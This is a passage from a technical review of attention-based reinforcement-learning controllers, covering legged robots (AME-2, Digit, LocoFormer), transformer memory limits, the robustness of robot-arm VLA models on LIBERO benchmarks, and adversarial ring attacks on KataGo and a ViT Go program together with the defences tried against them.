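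Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the query. In the 2025 design, it contains only the body state, and a robot can have the same posture in front of a stepping stone and a high platform even though they require different movements. AME-2's query also depends on a summary of the whole terrain, made by taking the largest value of each feature. This summary added 44 points to the average, but computing it does not involve attention. The tests did not include AME-2 without its attention layer, so it is hard to say how much of the 95.2% depends on attention.

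### From an accurate map to the robot's own cameras

A real robot has to map the ground with cameras that can't see behind obstacles. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second policy, the student, which uses a map built from depth images. A small CNN estimates the height of each point and how uncertain that estimate is. The student learned partly by copying the first policy and partly by reinforcement learning.

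On the four new terrains, the student succeeded in 82.4% of runs, compared with 60.7% for a version trained only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. On the training terrains, leaving out reinforcement learning lowered success by at most 9 percentage points, so it helped more on the new terrains. A recurrent policy that used depth images directly, with no map, averaged 51.5% on the new terrains. It beat the student on the obstacle course (99.8% against 89.1%) but did far worse wherever the robot had to step on small surfaces. The two policies differ in input as well as network, so these differences can't be attributed to the network alone.

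Removing 20% of the depth measurements did not hurt performance, perhaps because the policy makes the robot move more cautiously when the map is uncertain. Switching off one of the front cameras cut the success rate on the obstacle course from 89.1% to 1.1%, because the robot could no longer see the high obstacles it had to climb.

The real ANYmal-D ran back and forth over a parkour course at up to 2 metres per second, although neither the policy nor the mapping network had trained on such a course. In another test, it walked into a box whose top it couldn't see. The failed attempt brought the upper part of the box into view, the map stored it, and the robot climbed up on its next try. Most of the remaining failures on new terrain happen when the robot has to switch skills, for example from careful stepping to climbing. The better results also required more computing, about 60 days on a single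 consumer graphics processor compared with six days on a data-centre processor for the 2025 controller.

### Attention over the last third of a second

A robot can only infer that its backpack is heavy or the grass is wet from how its body has just responded, because a height map shows neither. If it commands a knee to bend by 30 degrees and the knee bends by only 20, something is probably weighing down or blocking the leg. A controller with attention over recent observations and actions can use this evidence to change the robot's behaviour without changing the network's weights. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

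Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, built such a controller for Digit, a humanoid 1.6 metres tall that walked without cameras. A small transformer attends to the last 16 pairs of observations and actions, which cover about a third of a second. As in the later work by Zhang and colleagues, training began with a teacher that knew the full state of the simulation. The transformer then learned from two losses at once,

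$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}),$$

where the first is the usual PPO loss and the second measures how far the student's choice of actions is from the teacher's. The weight λ shrinks to zero by about halfway through training, after which only the reward matters. Domain randomisation varied the robot's physics, the ground and the sensor delays throughout.

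Digit walked outdoors for a week of full-day tests on concrete, rubber and grass without falling. It also handled kinds of obstacles that were not in the simulator. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted its legs higher and faster on each new attempt until it got over. The manufacturer's own controller tended to shut down when a foot caught in the manufacturer's simulator. In ten runs on each terrain, the transformer and the manufacturer's controller did about equally well on slopes, but the transformer did better on steps and loose planks.

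Radosavovic and colleagues also compared the transformer with a fully connected network, a convolutional network over time and an LSTM. They tuned each network separately and controlled for size, which is more careful than most comparisons in this field. In 30 simulated trials, the transformer had the highest success rate by a considerable margin, and a longer history helped it walk faster on slopes. Thirty trials are few, but the result comes from reinforcement learning and favours attention over recurrence.

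### Unfamiliar and damaged bodies

A third of a second of memory is too short for a policy to work out what kind of body it controls. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) gave one policy a much longer memory and trained it to walk with almost any legged or wheeled robot. It was trained on about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels, with varied proportions, weights and motors. The policy isn't told which body it has.

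Storing every past step would make attention too slow, so LocoFormer divides its history into segments of, for example, 128 steps. While processing a segment, each layer can also attend to what the layer below computed for the previous segment. That result already contains information from the segment before it, so each layer extends the memory by one segment. With six layers, the policy can use up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds.

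The memory also continues after a fall. In training, the robot may make several attempts in one episode, and the policy maximises the total reward across them. If a fall reveals something about the body, a better next attempt can therefore make up for the reward lost in the fall.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on. The score is the average progress towards a goal, where 1 means reaching it. The table gives the average score and the scores for three individual robots.

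| Controller | Average of ten | Spot (four legs) | H1 (humanoid) | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Transformer with short memory | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| GRU | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Trained on that robot | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The transformer with short memory could attend to only 64 steps, but it received exact information about each body's structure. It nearly matched LocoFormer on Spot and H1 but failed almost completely on TRON1. A long memory seems to matter most for unusual bodies, and LocoFormer's more than made up for its lack of information about the body's dimensions.

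The GRU trained in the same way as LocoFormer, so its average of 0.37 is striking evidence for attention. But Liu and colleagues don't report how well the GRU controlled the robots it trained on. If it never learned to control those, its low scores reflect a failure to learn 100,000 bodies at once rather than a specific failure to adapt to new ones. The Procgen comparisons had the same problem.

The researchers then damaged or altered real robots. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two to three seconds. None of the robots used in training had three legs. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely enough to move forward. A robot with locked wheels started walking, then went back to rolling when they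 unlocked the wheels. In the hardest case, a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations. Training took about 500 times as much computing as training a controller for a single robot.

### The case against transformers as memory

Other researchers have found that transformers work poorly as memory for reinforcement learning. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says transformers have had a more modest impact there than in supervised learning, and attributes this to their lack of recurrence and to the computation attention requires, which grows with the square of the history's length.

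*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) makes the theoretical case. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the policy can't observe the full state. In one of the paper's examples, PARITY, an agent observes a string of 0s and 1s and must decide whether the number of 1s is even. A recurrent network can solve this by storing a single bit and flipping it each time it observes a 1.

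Attention has to work from the whole string at once, and each symbol's influence shrinks as the string grows. Suppose an attention layer gives every symbol equal weight and so outputs the share of ones. In a string of 10 symbols, going from five ones to six changes the output from 0.5 to 0.6. In a string of 1,000, going from 500 ones to 501 changes it only from 0.500 to 0.501, yet the correct answer still flips. Lu and colleagues rely on a proof that changing one earlier symbol in a string of length n can change a softmax transformer's final output by only about 1/n. If the rest of the policy responds smoothly to that output, the agent can't solve PARITY for strings of every length. Veličković and colleagues showed a similar dilution when they bounded the weight any one item can receive.

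A second theorem in the paper covers even harder tasks, but it relies on an unproved conjecture about computational complexity. Lu and colleagues also found no existing benchmark with discrete states that is hard enough for the theorem to apply.

In experiments, they compared a transformer with an LSTM and an LRU, a recurrent network whose memory follows a simple linear rule,

$$x_t = \lambda x_{t-1} + u_t,$$

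where u_t is computed from the new input and λ sets how slowly the memory x fades. With λ close to 1, this is nearly the running sum that Char and Schneider found useful and that attention can't easily compute. The test used four simulated walking robots, each with either its velocities or its positions hidden. On a normalised scale, the LRU averaged 88.2, the LSTM 74.6 and the transformer 39.3. Lu and colleagues write that both recurrent networks beat the transformer in all eight tasks, but their own table shows the LSTM ahead in only five. The LRU did win all eight. When nothing was hidden, the three networks performed about equally well, so the transformer's weakness was in reconstructing the missing information.

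The transformer did well when the task required only memory. It matched the LRU and clearly beat the LSTM in a corridor where the agent sees a cue at the start and needs it at the end. This fits Char and Schneider's expectation that attention suits tasks with a single event to recall.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports that replacing an agent's GRU memory with a transformer lowered performance in every configuration tested. The paper used a different kind of training, in which an agent learns from stored data and then has to perform tasks it wasn't given in advance, and ran the test on one simulated walker whose observations flickered on and off.

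These findings conflict less with the results on real robots than they seem to. The PARITY theorem concerns histories of unlimited length, while the Digit controller uses only 16 steps. The Digit and LocoFormer controllers also receive direct measurements of the joints, and what they have to infer, such as a payload or the length of a leg, mostly stays constant for many steps. Averaging over the past is a reasonable way to estimate a constant. Hidden velocities change at every step, so a memory that updates at every step suits them better. The amount of training could matter as well, since LocoFormer was trained on far more varied bodies than the four in Lu and colleagues' test. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

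### Histories longer than those in training

A recent comparison suggests that the length of the history is a large part of the problem. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained several memories with the same algorithm and inputs on tasks of at most 500 steps, then ran them for 4,000 steps without further training. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and a door, and should get faster once it knows where they are. In the other, it must reach goals in a maze where the effects of its actions have been scrambled.

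One transformer attended to its entire history. Another attended to at most the last 32 steps, plus a summary of all earlier steps, which it rewrote every 32 steps. The long-run columns show the number of doors or goals in 500 steps.

| Memory | Doors, 500-step task | Doors, end of long run | Goals, end of long run | Goals, after three changes of maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
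| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 | 16.1 |
| Transformer with summary | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 | 23.0 |

At the length used in training, the full-history transformer performed about as well as the GRU in the dark room and better in the maze, where it reached 74% of the goals, compared with the GRU's 64%. Over the long run in the maze, the transformer almost stopped reaching goals while the GRU kept reaching them, a difference that a 500-step test would not have shown.

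The transformer with a summary did best in all the long runs, so attention itself wasn't the problem. Interference from old memories doesn't fully explain the full-history transformer's decline, because its performance still fell in the maze when Wang and colleagues erased its memory at the start of every attempt. Position codes beyond those used in training may have caused the decline. Even with the summary, the agent recovered in only about a third of the new layouts when the key and door moved during a run.

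LocoFormer's design at least prevents its stored history from growing too long. On a real robot, it keeps only as many past steps as it could attend to directly during training, however long the robot has been walking.

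## Robot-arm policies built on large pretrained transformers

Most of the attention networks in the earlier cases were small and trained from scratch for one kind of task. Perhaps attention makes controllers robust only at a much larger scale, after pretraining on huge collections of images and text. In the driving tests, frozen pretrained features did help more than replacing a CNN with a vision transformer. Robot arms offer a better test because many of their controllers now use pretrained transformers with billions of parameters.

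Researchers call such a controller a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It starts as a vision-language model, a transformer that has learned to relate images to text. Engineers then train it on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into arm movements. OpenVLA, an open model with a 7-billion-parameter language network, divides the range of each movement command into 256 bins and outputs the bin numbers as if they were words. Newer models such as π0.5 start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements. Nearly all of this training is imitation, though some teams add reinforcement learning afterwards. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes getting reinforcement learning to work for robots as the field's main unsolved problem.

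### 240 pretrained encoders

In an earlier study, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2022), Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues tested pretraining without large transformers. A robot finger with three joints had to reach a cube or push it to a target. The researchers trained 240 encoders to compress an image into ten numbers, using simulated images of cubes in eight colours. They then froze the encoders and used reinforcement learning to train 11,520 small, fully connected policies on those numbers, with cubes in only four of the colours.

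Many policies for the reaching task were robust. When the researchers replaced the cube with a sphere in colours even the encoder had never processed, almost 70% of the policies still brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. The researchers also ran 50 policies on a real robot without further training, and about 80% of them got within 5 cm of a green or blue cube. However, they had chosen those 50 because a quick test predicted they would do well.

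The test is to train a small network to read facts such as the cube's position from the encoder's ten numbers, then measure its error on images unlike those it trained on. This takes about a thousandth of the computing needed to train one reaching policy. Encoders that did well on this test tended to produce robust policies, while a policy's training reward did not predict how it would handle colours new to the encoder. That makes sense, because a policy can't reach for a cube if its input puts the cube in the wrong place. But nearly all these changes affected only what the camera recorded, so the finger still had to make the same movement for a cube in the same position.

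### LIBERO-Plus

The usual test for VLA models is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The best models succeed more than 95% of the time, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions. A model can therefore score highly by repeating what it memorised.

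*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Average success fell by 62 percentage points when the main camera was moved and by 60 when the arm started in a different pose. It fell by 40 points with image noise, 30 with extra or displaced objects, 30 with new lighting, 25 with a reworded instruction and 23 with a new background.

Newer models do much better. The table gives success rates in percent on the full benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. The results in the first three columns come from Fei and colleagues' tests. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the other two and introduces the model in the last column. All five models were trained on the standard, unaltered LIBERO demonstrations.

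| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 13.8 | 56.4 | 78.4 | 91.1 |
| Starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 31.9 | 73.6 | 93.0 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 58.8 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Background | 34.8 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 99.4 |
| Noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 95.9 |
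| Objects moved or added | 28.5 | 68.9 | 74.2 | 84.5 | 90.2 |
| All altered tasks | 15.6 | 53.6 | 69.6 | 84.4 | 94.6 |

CogACT2 loses only about five points overall, so the best models no longer show the collapse that Fei and colleagues reported in 2025. Other models from 2026 still have trouble with new camera positions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% with new starting poses but 60.9% with new camera positions. A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 60.8% with new starting poses and 65.7% with new camera positions. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

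*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) offers an explanation for these two weaknesses. Many models output movements in coordinates fixed to the room, so they must learn how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room. Moving the camera changes that correspondence, but the demonstrations contain only one version of it. CogACT2 avoids some of this difficulty by expressing movements relative to the camera.

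Its pretraining also included these kinds of variation. Besides using 9,844 hours of robot demonstrations, Liang and colleagues drew virtual robot arms into about 24 million still images, with random camera positions and starting poses, and calculated the movement each instruction required. So although a moved camera was new relative to the LIBERO demonstrations, the model had probably trained on similar changes before.

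A second camera on the arm's wrist can also help. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4% with its wrist camera, while a version without one scored 10.4%. Moving the main camera doesn't change the wrist camera's view of the target.

OpenVLA-OFT scored well on reworded instructions partly because it ignored the words. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. But when they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success fell almost to zero, because it tended to fetch the original object.

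Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT. Two changes together lowered success by more than their separate effects would predict. In the driving policies, combined changes sometimes did less harm than predicted, so tests of single changes can either underestimate or overestimate the effect of several changes at once.

### When the arm has to move differently

In most LIBERO-Plus tests, a movement close to the demonstrated one still works. For LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, the wording of the instructions and the background, but they also included tests where such a movement fails, by moving objects to new places and asking for different tasks in familiar scenes.

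Models that scored above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark succeeded far less often when researchers moved the objects or changed the task. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when an object was far from its usual position. In some trials, the arm reached for a bottle of salad dressing that the researchers had removed, and it made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

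This problem is still largely unsolved. CogACT2 scores 98.9% with reworded instructions and 87.7% with altered objects, but only 32.7% when objects move and 33.5% when the task changes. Those are the highest scores among the twelve models Liang and colleagues compare. More training in the standard scenes may not be enough. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) describes a policy that scored 18% with moved objects and 21% with changed tasks after further closed-loop training on standard LIBERO.

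In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied what the arm does when it fails by running π0.5 on 381 altered tasks and labelling its behaviour. In 69% of the runs, it carried out a familiar task or a mixture of familiar ones, most often the scene's original task. It followed or nearly followed the changed request in 27%, and its movements lost all structure in only 4%. The agent that ran past the moved coin similarly kept its skills but used them for the wrong purpose.

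In all nine trials where the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them by 10 cm, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for the object that had taken the target's place. The adjustment shows that the arm was not just replaying a recording.

Chen and colleagues tested the role of attention directly in π0.5, where the part that outputs movements attends to keys and values computed from the image and the instruction. At every step, they replaced these with keys and values from a different task, leaving the real scene and instruction unchanged. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 control runs, though it never completed the other task. Attention evidently influences which task the arm attempts, but nothing in the mechanism ensures that it is the correct one.

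Chen and colleagues trace the wrong choices to the demonstrations. In LIBERO, each instruction always comes with nearly the same movement, so a model can fit the data by learning which movement goes with which instruction. It can still do this when given more demonstrations of the same kind. When they increased the training data from a quarter of the original set to all of it, success with moved objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success in the ordinary tests.

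To address this, they added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. They mirrored the simulated scenes, replayed the mirrored movements and kept the runs that succeeded. They then trained the model on each original demonstration paired with its mirrored version. This raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials. Both real-arm models trained on 400 demonstrations, so the gain did not come from more data.

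The new scenes also have to look different from the old ones. When the researchers mirrored one group of scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, but the required movement changed. The model could not distinguish the two versions, and its success rate on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

### The same networks with different data

All the VLA models in these tests use attention, so attention is not enough to prevent the failures, even with billions of parameters and extensive pretraining. The successes can't be credited to attention either, because the comparisons include no equally large, equally pretrained network without it. Some of the comparisons do use the same network with different data.

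Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was changed. The added demonstrations included the same kinds of change as the test, so the test no longer presented the model with an unfamiliar kind of change.

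The effect is even larger on RoboTwin 2.0, a newer benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. Its harder scenes randomly vary the lighting, textures, table height, wording and surrounding clutter. Liang and colleagues list a success rate in these scenes of 1.9% for a model called Fast-WAM when trained on 50 plain demonstrations per task, and 91.8% when trained on a further 500 randomised ones. The second training set was eleven times as large, so variety may not account for the whole gain. CogACT2 reached 74.0% with only the plain demonstrations. Broad pretraining can apparently replace some of the variety in a task's own demonstrations, though the two models differ in other ways.

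High scores on LIBERO don't mean that robot arms can now do most tabletop tasks. RoboDojo, another 2026 benchmark, has 42 tasks that test precision, memory and long sequences as well as generalisation. The best model in Liang and colleagues' comparison succeeded on 32.3% of its RoboDojo attempts, and CogACT2 succeeded on 26.5%.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on one model

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared two ways of training the same network, OpenVLA, to pick up an object with a simulated arm and put it in a container. One version learned to imitate 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes the arm's path. Beyond that number, more demonstrations no longer helped. The other version learned to imitate 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct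 object and 1.0 for placing it. Training varied the tables, objects and positions, and the tests used new ones.

The two versions did about equally well in the training conditions, but the PPO version's success was 42.6% higher on unseen objects and tables. The benefit depended on the kind of novelty:

- With new tables, textures and image noise, the two methods did about equally well.
- With new objects and instructions, PPO did better, most clearly when the object itself was unfamiliar.
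- With new object positions, new starting poses and objects that moved during the task, PPO did much better.

Liu and colleagues suggest that trial and error took the arm through a wider range of positions and hand angles than the planner's demonstrations did. The PPO version had practised recovering from failed grasps. The imitation version kept going after a missed grasp, probably because the planner never missed. In one run it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. Exploration doesn't offer the same advantage with new textures, because it doesn't add any to the training images.

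Among these cases, this is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can make an attention network more robust than imitation does. But it covers only one simulated task, and the demonstrations contained no mistakes. Training the imitation policy with DAgger, using the planner as the expert, might have closed some of the gap.

### A reasoning model trained only by reward

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy without demonstrations. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model. At each step, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text, and outputs the hand's next position and angle. Conventional software then moves the joints. The training algorithm runs several attempts from the same starting point and makes the outputs from successful attempts more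 likely.

The model succeeded in 1.6% of LIBERO episodes before this training and 74.4% after it. The table compares it with two imitation-trained models, π0.5 (scores cited by Tang and colleagues) and CogACT2 (scores reported by Liang and colleagues).

| Test | π0.5 | CogACT2 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.9 | 99.4 | 74.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7 | 94.6 | 62.2 |
| LIBERO-PRO, average | 53.3 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
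| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | 20.8 | 32.7 | 57.5 |
| LIBERO-PRO, task changed | 0.75 | 33.5 | 57.4 |

CogACT2 and the reasoning model have almost the same average on LIBERO-PRO, but CogACT2 does better when the familiar movement still works, and the reasoning model does better when it doesn't.

The 0.75% figure for π0.5 may be too low. Liang and colleagues list 25.3% for the same model and kind of change, and Chen and colleagues had to correct how the benchmark passes instructions to the model. The reasoning model still leads by a large margin when compared with the higher figure.

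That lead can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the reasoning model is also about eight times the size of π0.5, began as a different pretrained model and reasons before it moves. The reasoning clearly matters, since the model's success on LIBERO fell to 21.9% when Tang and colleagues set it to reason more briefly. They suggest that the model could already understand the instructions and that reinforcement learning taught it to act on them.

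After further training on two tasks in another simulator, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials of those tasks on a real two-armed robot it had never trained on. The original Qwen model succeeded in none. However, the further-trained model takes about 4.3 seconds to reason before each movement, even on a fast data-centre processor.

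## A Go program rebuilt with a vision transformer

In most tests so far, researchers decided in advance what to change, such as the lighting, the terrain or the position of an object. A policy that passes such tests may still fail badly in conditions that nobody tried. The board game Go allows a more demanding test, because researchers can train an opponent to look for whatever a Go program handles worst. Such opponents exposed a weakness in programs built on CNNs. One team then used reinforcement learning to train a Go program with a ViT, to find out whether attention would remove the weakness.

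In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that the opponent can't capture is "alive", and much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive.

### Self-play and search

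KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself (self-play). Its network takes in the board and outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimated chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. Each "visit" follows one line of play to a new position, which the network evaluates, so more visits mean a larger search. Training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search ranked highest and who won the game.

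*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Its training resembled KataGo's own, except that it always played against KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As it began to beat early, weak versions, it moved on to stronger ones that used more search.

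The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second opponent, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. KataGo's losses fell only slowly as it searched more. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

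### The ring

The second opponent loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, as an amateur would, but it doesn't detect the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changes that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

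A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a KataGo program that started with nine extra stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. In ordinary play, the human needs the extra stones. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. But Shin had a two-stone advantage and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

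### Why the CNN was a suspect

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the ring-building opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. People have since used the method against several more. As far as is publicly known, all these programs used CNNs.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the CNN had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on large groups. For example, suppose a network counts the empty points next to a group by passing a running total from stone to stone. The total stops growing at the end of a line of stones, but in a ring it returns to its starting point and keeps growing, so the network may count two empty points as four, then six, and judge the ring to be much safer than it is. Nobody has shown that KataGo counts this way, but such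 a rule would work on nearly every group in normal games.

If the CNN was to blame, it was probably because its design made a local rule easy to learn, not because information couldn't cross the board. Each convolutional layer usually extends the area that can influence a point by one point in every direction. Each block has two such layers, so a six-block network can relate points up to 12 apart, which is less than the width of the board. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a network this shallow may play very large groups badly. But the version that lost 97% of its games had 40 blocks, enough for information to cross the board several times.

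Attention seemed a natural remedy because a single layer connects every pair of points on the board. But a direct connection between two distant stones does not show whether they belong to the same group, since that depends on the stones between them. Attention is also poorly suited to counting, as Char and Schneider's experiments with running sums suggested.

### The same weakness without a CNN

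In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) replaced KataGo's CNN with a 16-layer ViT and otherwise trained the program in a similar way. It learned only from its own games, so it could not have picked up the weakness from games played by a CNN. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one GPU. With 32,768 visits per move, the program played at about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman.

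The researchers tested the ViT program against two opponents. The first was Wang and colleagues' original ring-builder, which had trained only against CNNs. It won 2.5% of its games when the ViT program used 512 visits, close to the 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. That rate is low, but a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat a program this strong. The second opponent was the same ring-builder after further training against the ViT program. It won 78% of its games, even though the ViT program used 65,536 visits. A human expert could also carry out this attack.

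The ViT program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11 points, so the weakness doesn't require a full-sized board.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not the cause of the weakness, but their experiment shows only that removing the CNN is not enough to remove it. A CNN could still make the weakness worse. Testing that would require a CNN program of similar strength, trained for the same time and attacked with the same effort. The ViT program had about one thirty-eighth of the training that KataGo had when Wang and colleagues attacked it. More training might have helped, though it did not protect KataGo.

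Tseng and colleagues also say that a much deeper ViT or a different architecture might solve the problem. That seems possible because tracing which stones are connected may take many steps, and each layer can perform only a few.

### A hybrid network and KataGo's new transformers

Mixing convolutional and transformer blocks can work better than using either kind alone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first compared small networks trained by self-play on a 9 by 9 board. Against a set of KataGo networks, a pure CNN won 54.6% of its games and a pure transformer won 39.9%. The best network, which placed one transformer block after every two convolutional blocks, won 60.8%. Putting a transformer block first lowered the win rate to 43.9%, which suggests that the network needs to extract local patterns before relating distant ones.

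For the full-sized board, they trained a ten-block CNN and a ten-block hybrid and tested both on 24 games involving Wang and colleagues' ring-builder. The attack's estimated probability of success was 70.4% against the CNN and 23.9% against the hybrid. This is the best evidence that attention helps with rings, but it comes from a fixed set of games. An opponent trained against the hybrid might do much better, as happened with the ViT program.

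Transformers have since become much stronger at Go. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues found that their ViT was weaker than a CNN with the same compute per move. In July 2026, the KataGo project released its first transformer networks, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. It began switching self-play to them in August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. No one appears to have published an attack on these networks. An attack would show how a far stronger transformer handles rings, but it could not isolate the effect of attention, because KataGo's training has included ring positions since 2022.

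### Two defences by adversarial training

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made ring positions as a defence, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program no longer lost to the original ring-building opponent.

Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence that took nine rounds of training. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The opponent then trained against the improved program. By the end, the program could beat every opponent from the earlier rounds.

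They tested both defences by training new opponents. The table shows the percentage of games that each opponent won when the program used 512, 4,096 or 65,536 visits per move. The last column gives the opponent's total training compute as a percentage of the program's.

| Program and opponent | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 | Compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | – | 97 | – | 10 |
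| KataGo December 2023, ring attack | – | 65 | 27 | 13 |
| KataGo December 2023, "gift" attack | 91 | – | – | 6 |
| KataGo May 2024, ring attack | – | 75 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds, final opponent | – | 59 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds, separate opponent | 81 | 4 | – | 5 |

Both defences reduced the losses at 4,096 visits, but neither came close to stopping them. The nine-round program did slightly better against its strongest attacker, which also needed more training. But it was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo with equal search. KataGo's developer used far fewer ring positions, partly to keep KataGo strong in normal games.

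Most of the successful new attacks still used rings, but they differed from the old ones in details that make little difference to a human defender, such as the shape of the small group inside. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes one that builds the bamboo joint, a common and usually strong formation, into the ring. The programs had learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general principle. The "gift" attack, which was a new kind, gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could win them back, when a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture.

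In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, but this would require a way to find them with less computing.

### Self-play as the remaining suspect

Since the CNN is apparently not the cause, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining one. In self-play, both sides use the same network and so have the same blind spots. If the network wrongly treats a ring as safe, its owner is unlikely to defend it and the opponent is unlikely to attack it. Few games then end with the capture of a ring, so training does little to correct the value estimate. The simulated walkers lacked practice at recovering for much the same reason.

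Idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play trains on a limited sample of games and doesn't have to find every way of beating an opponent once one works. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) makes this contrast and proposes searching for many different opponents instead. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying *policy-space response oracles*, a method that also trains a policy against a growing population of opponents.

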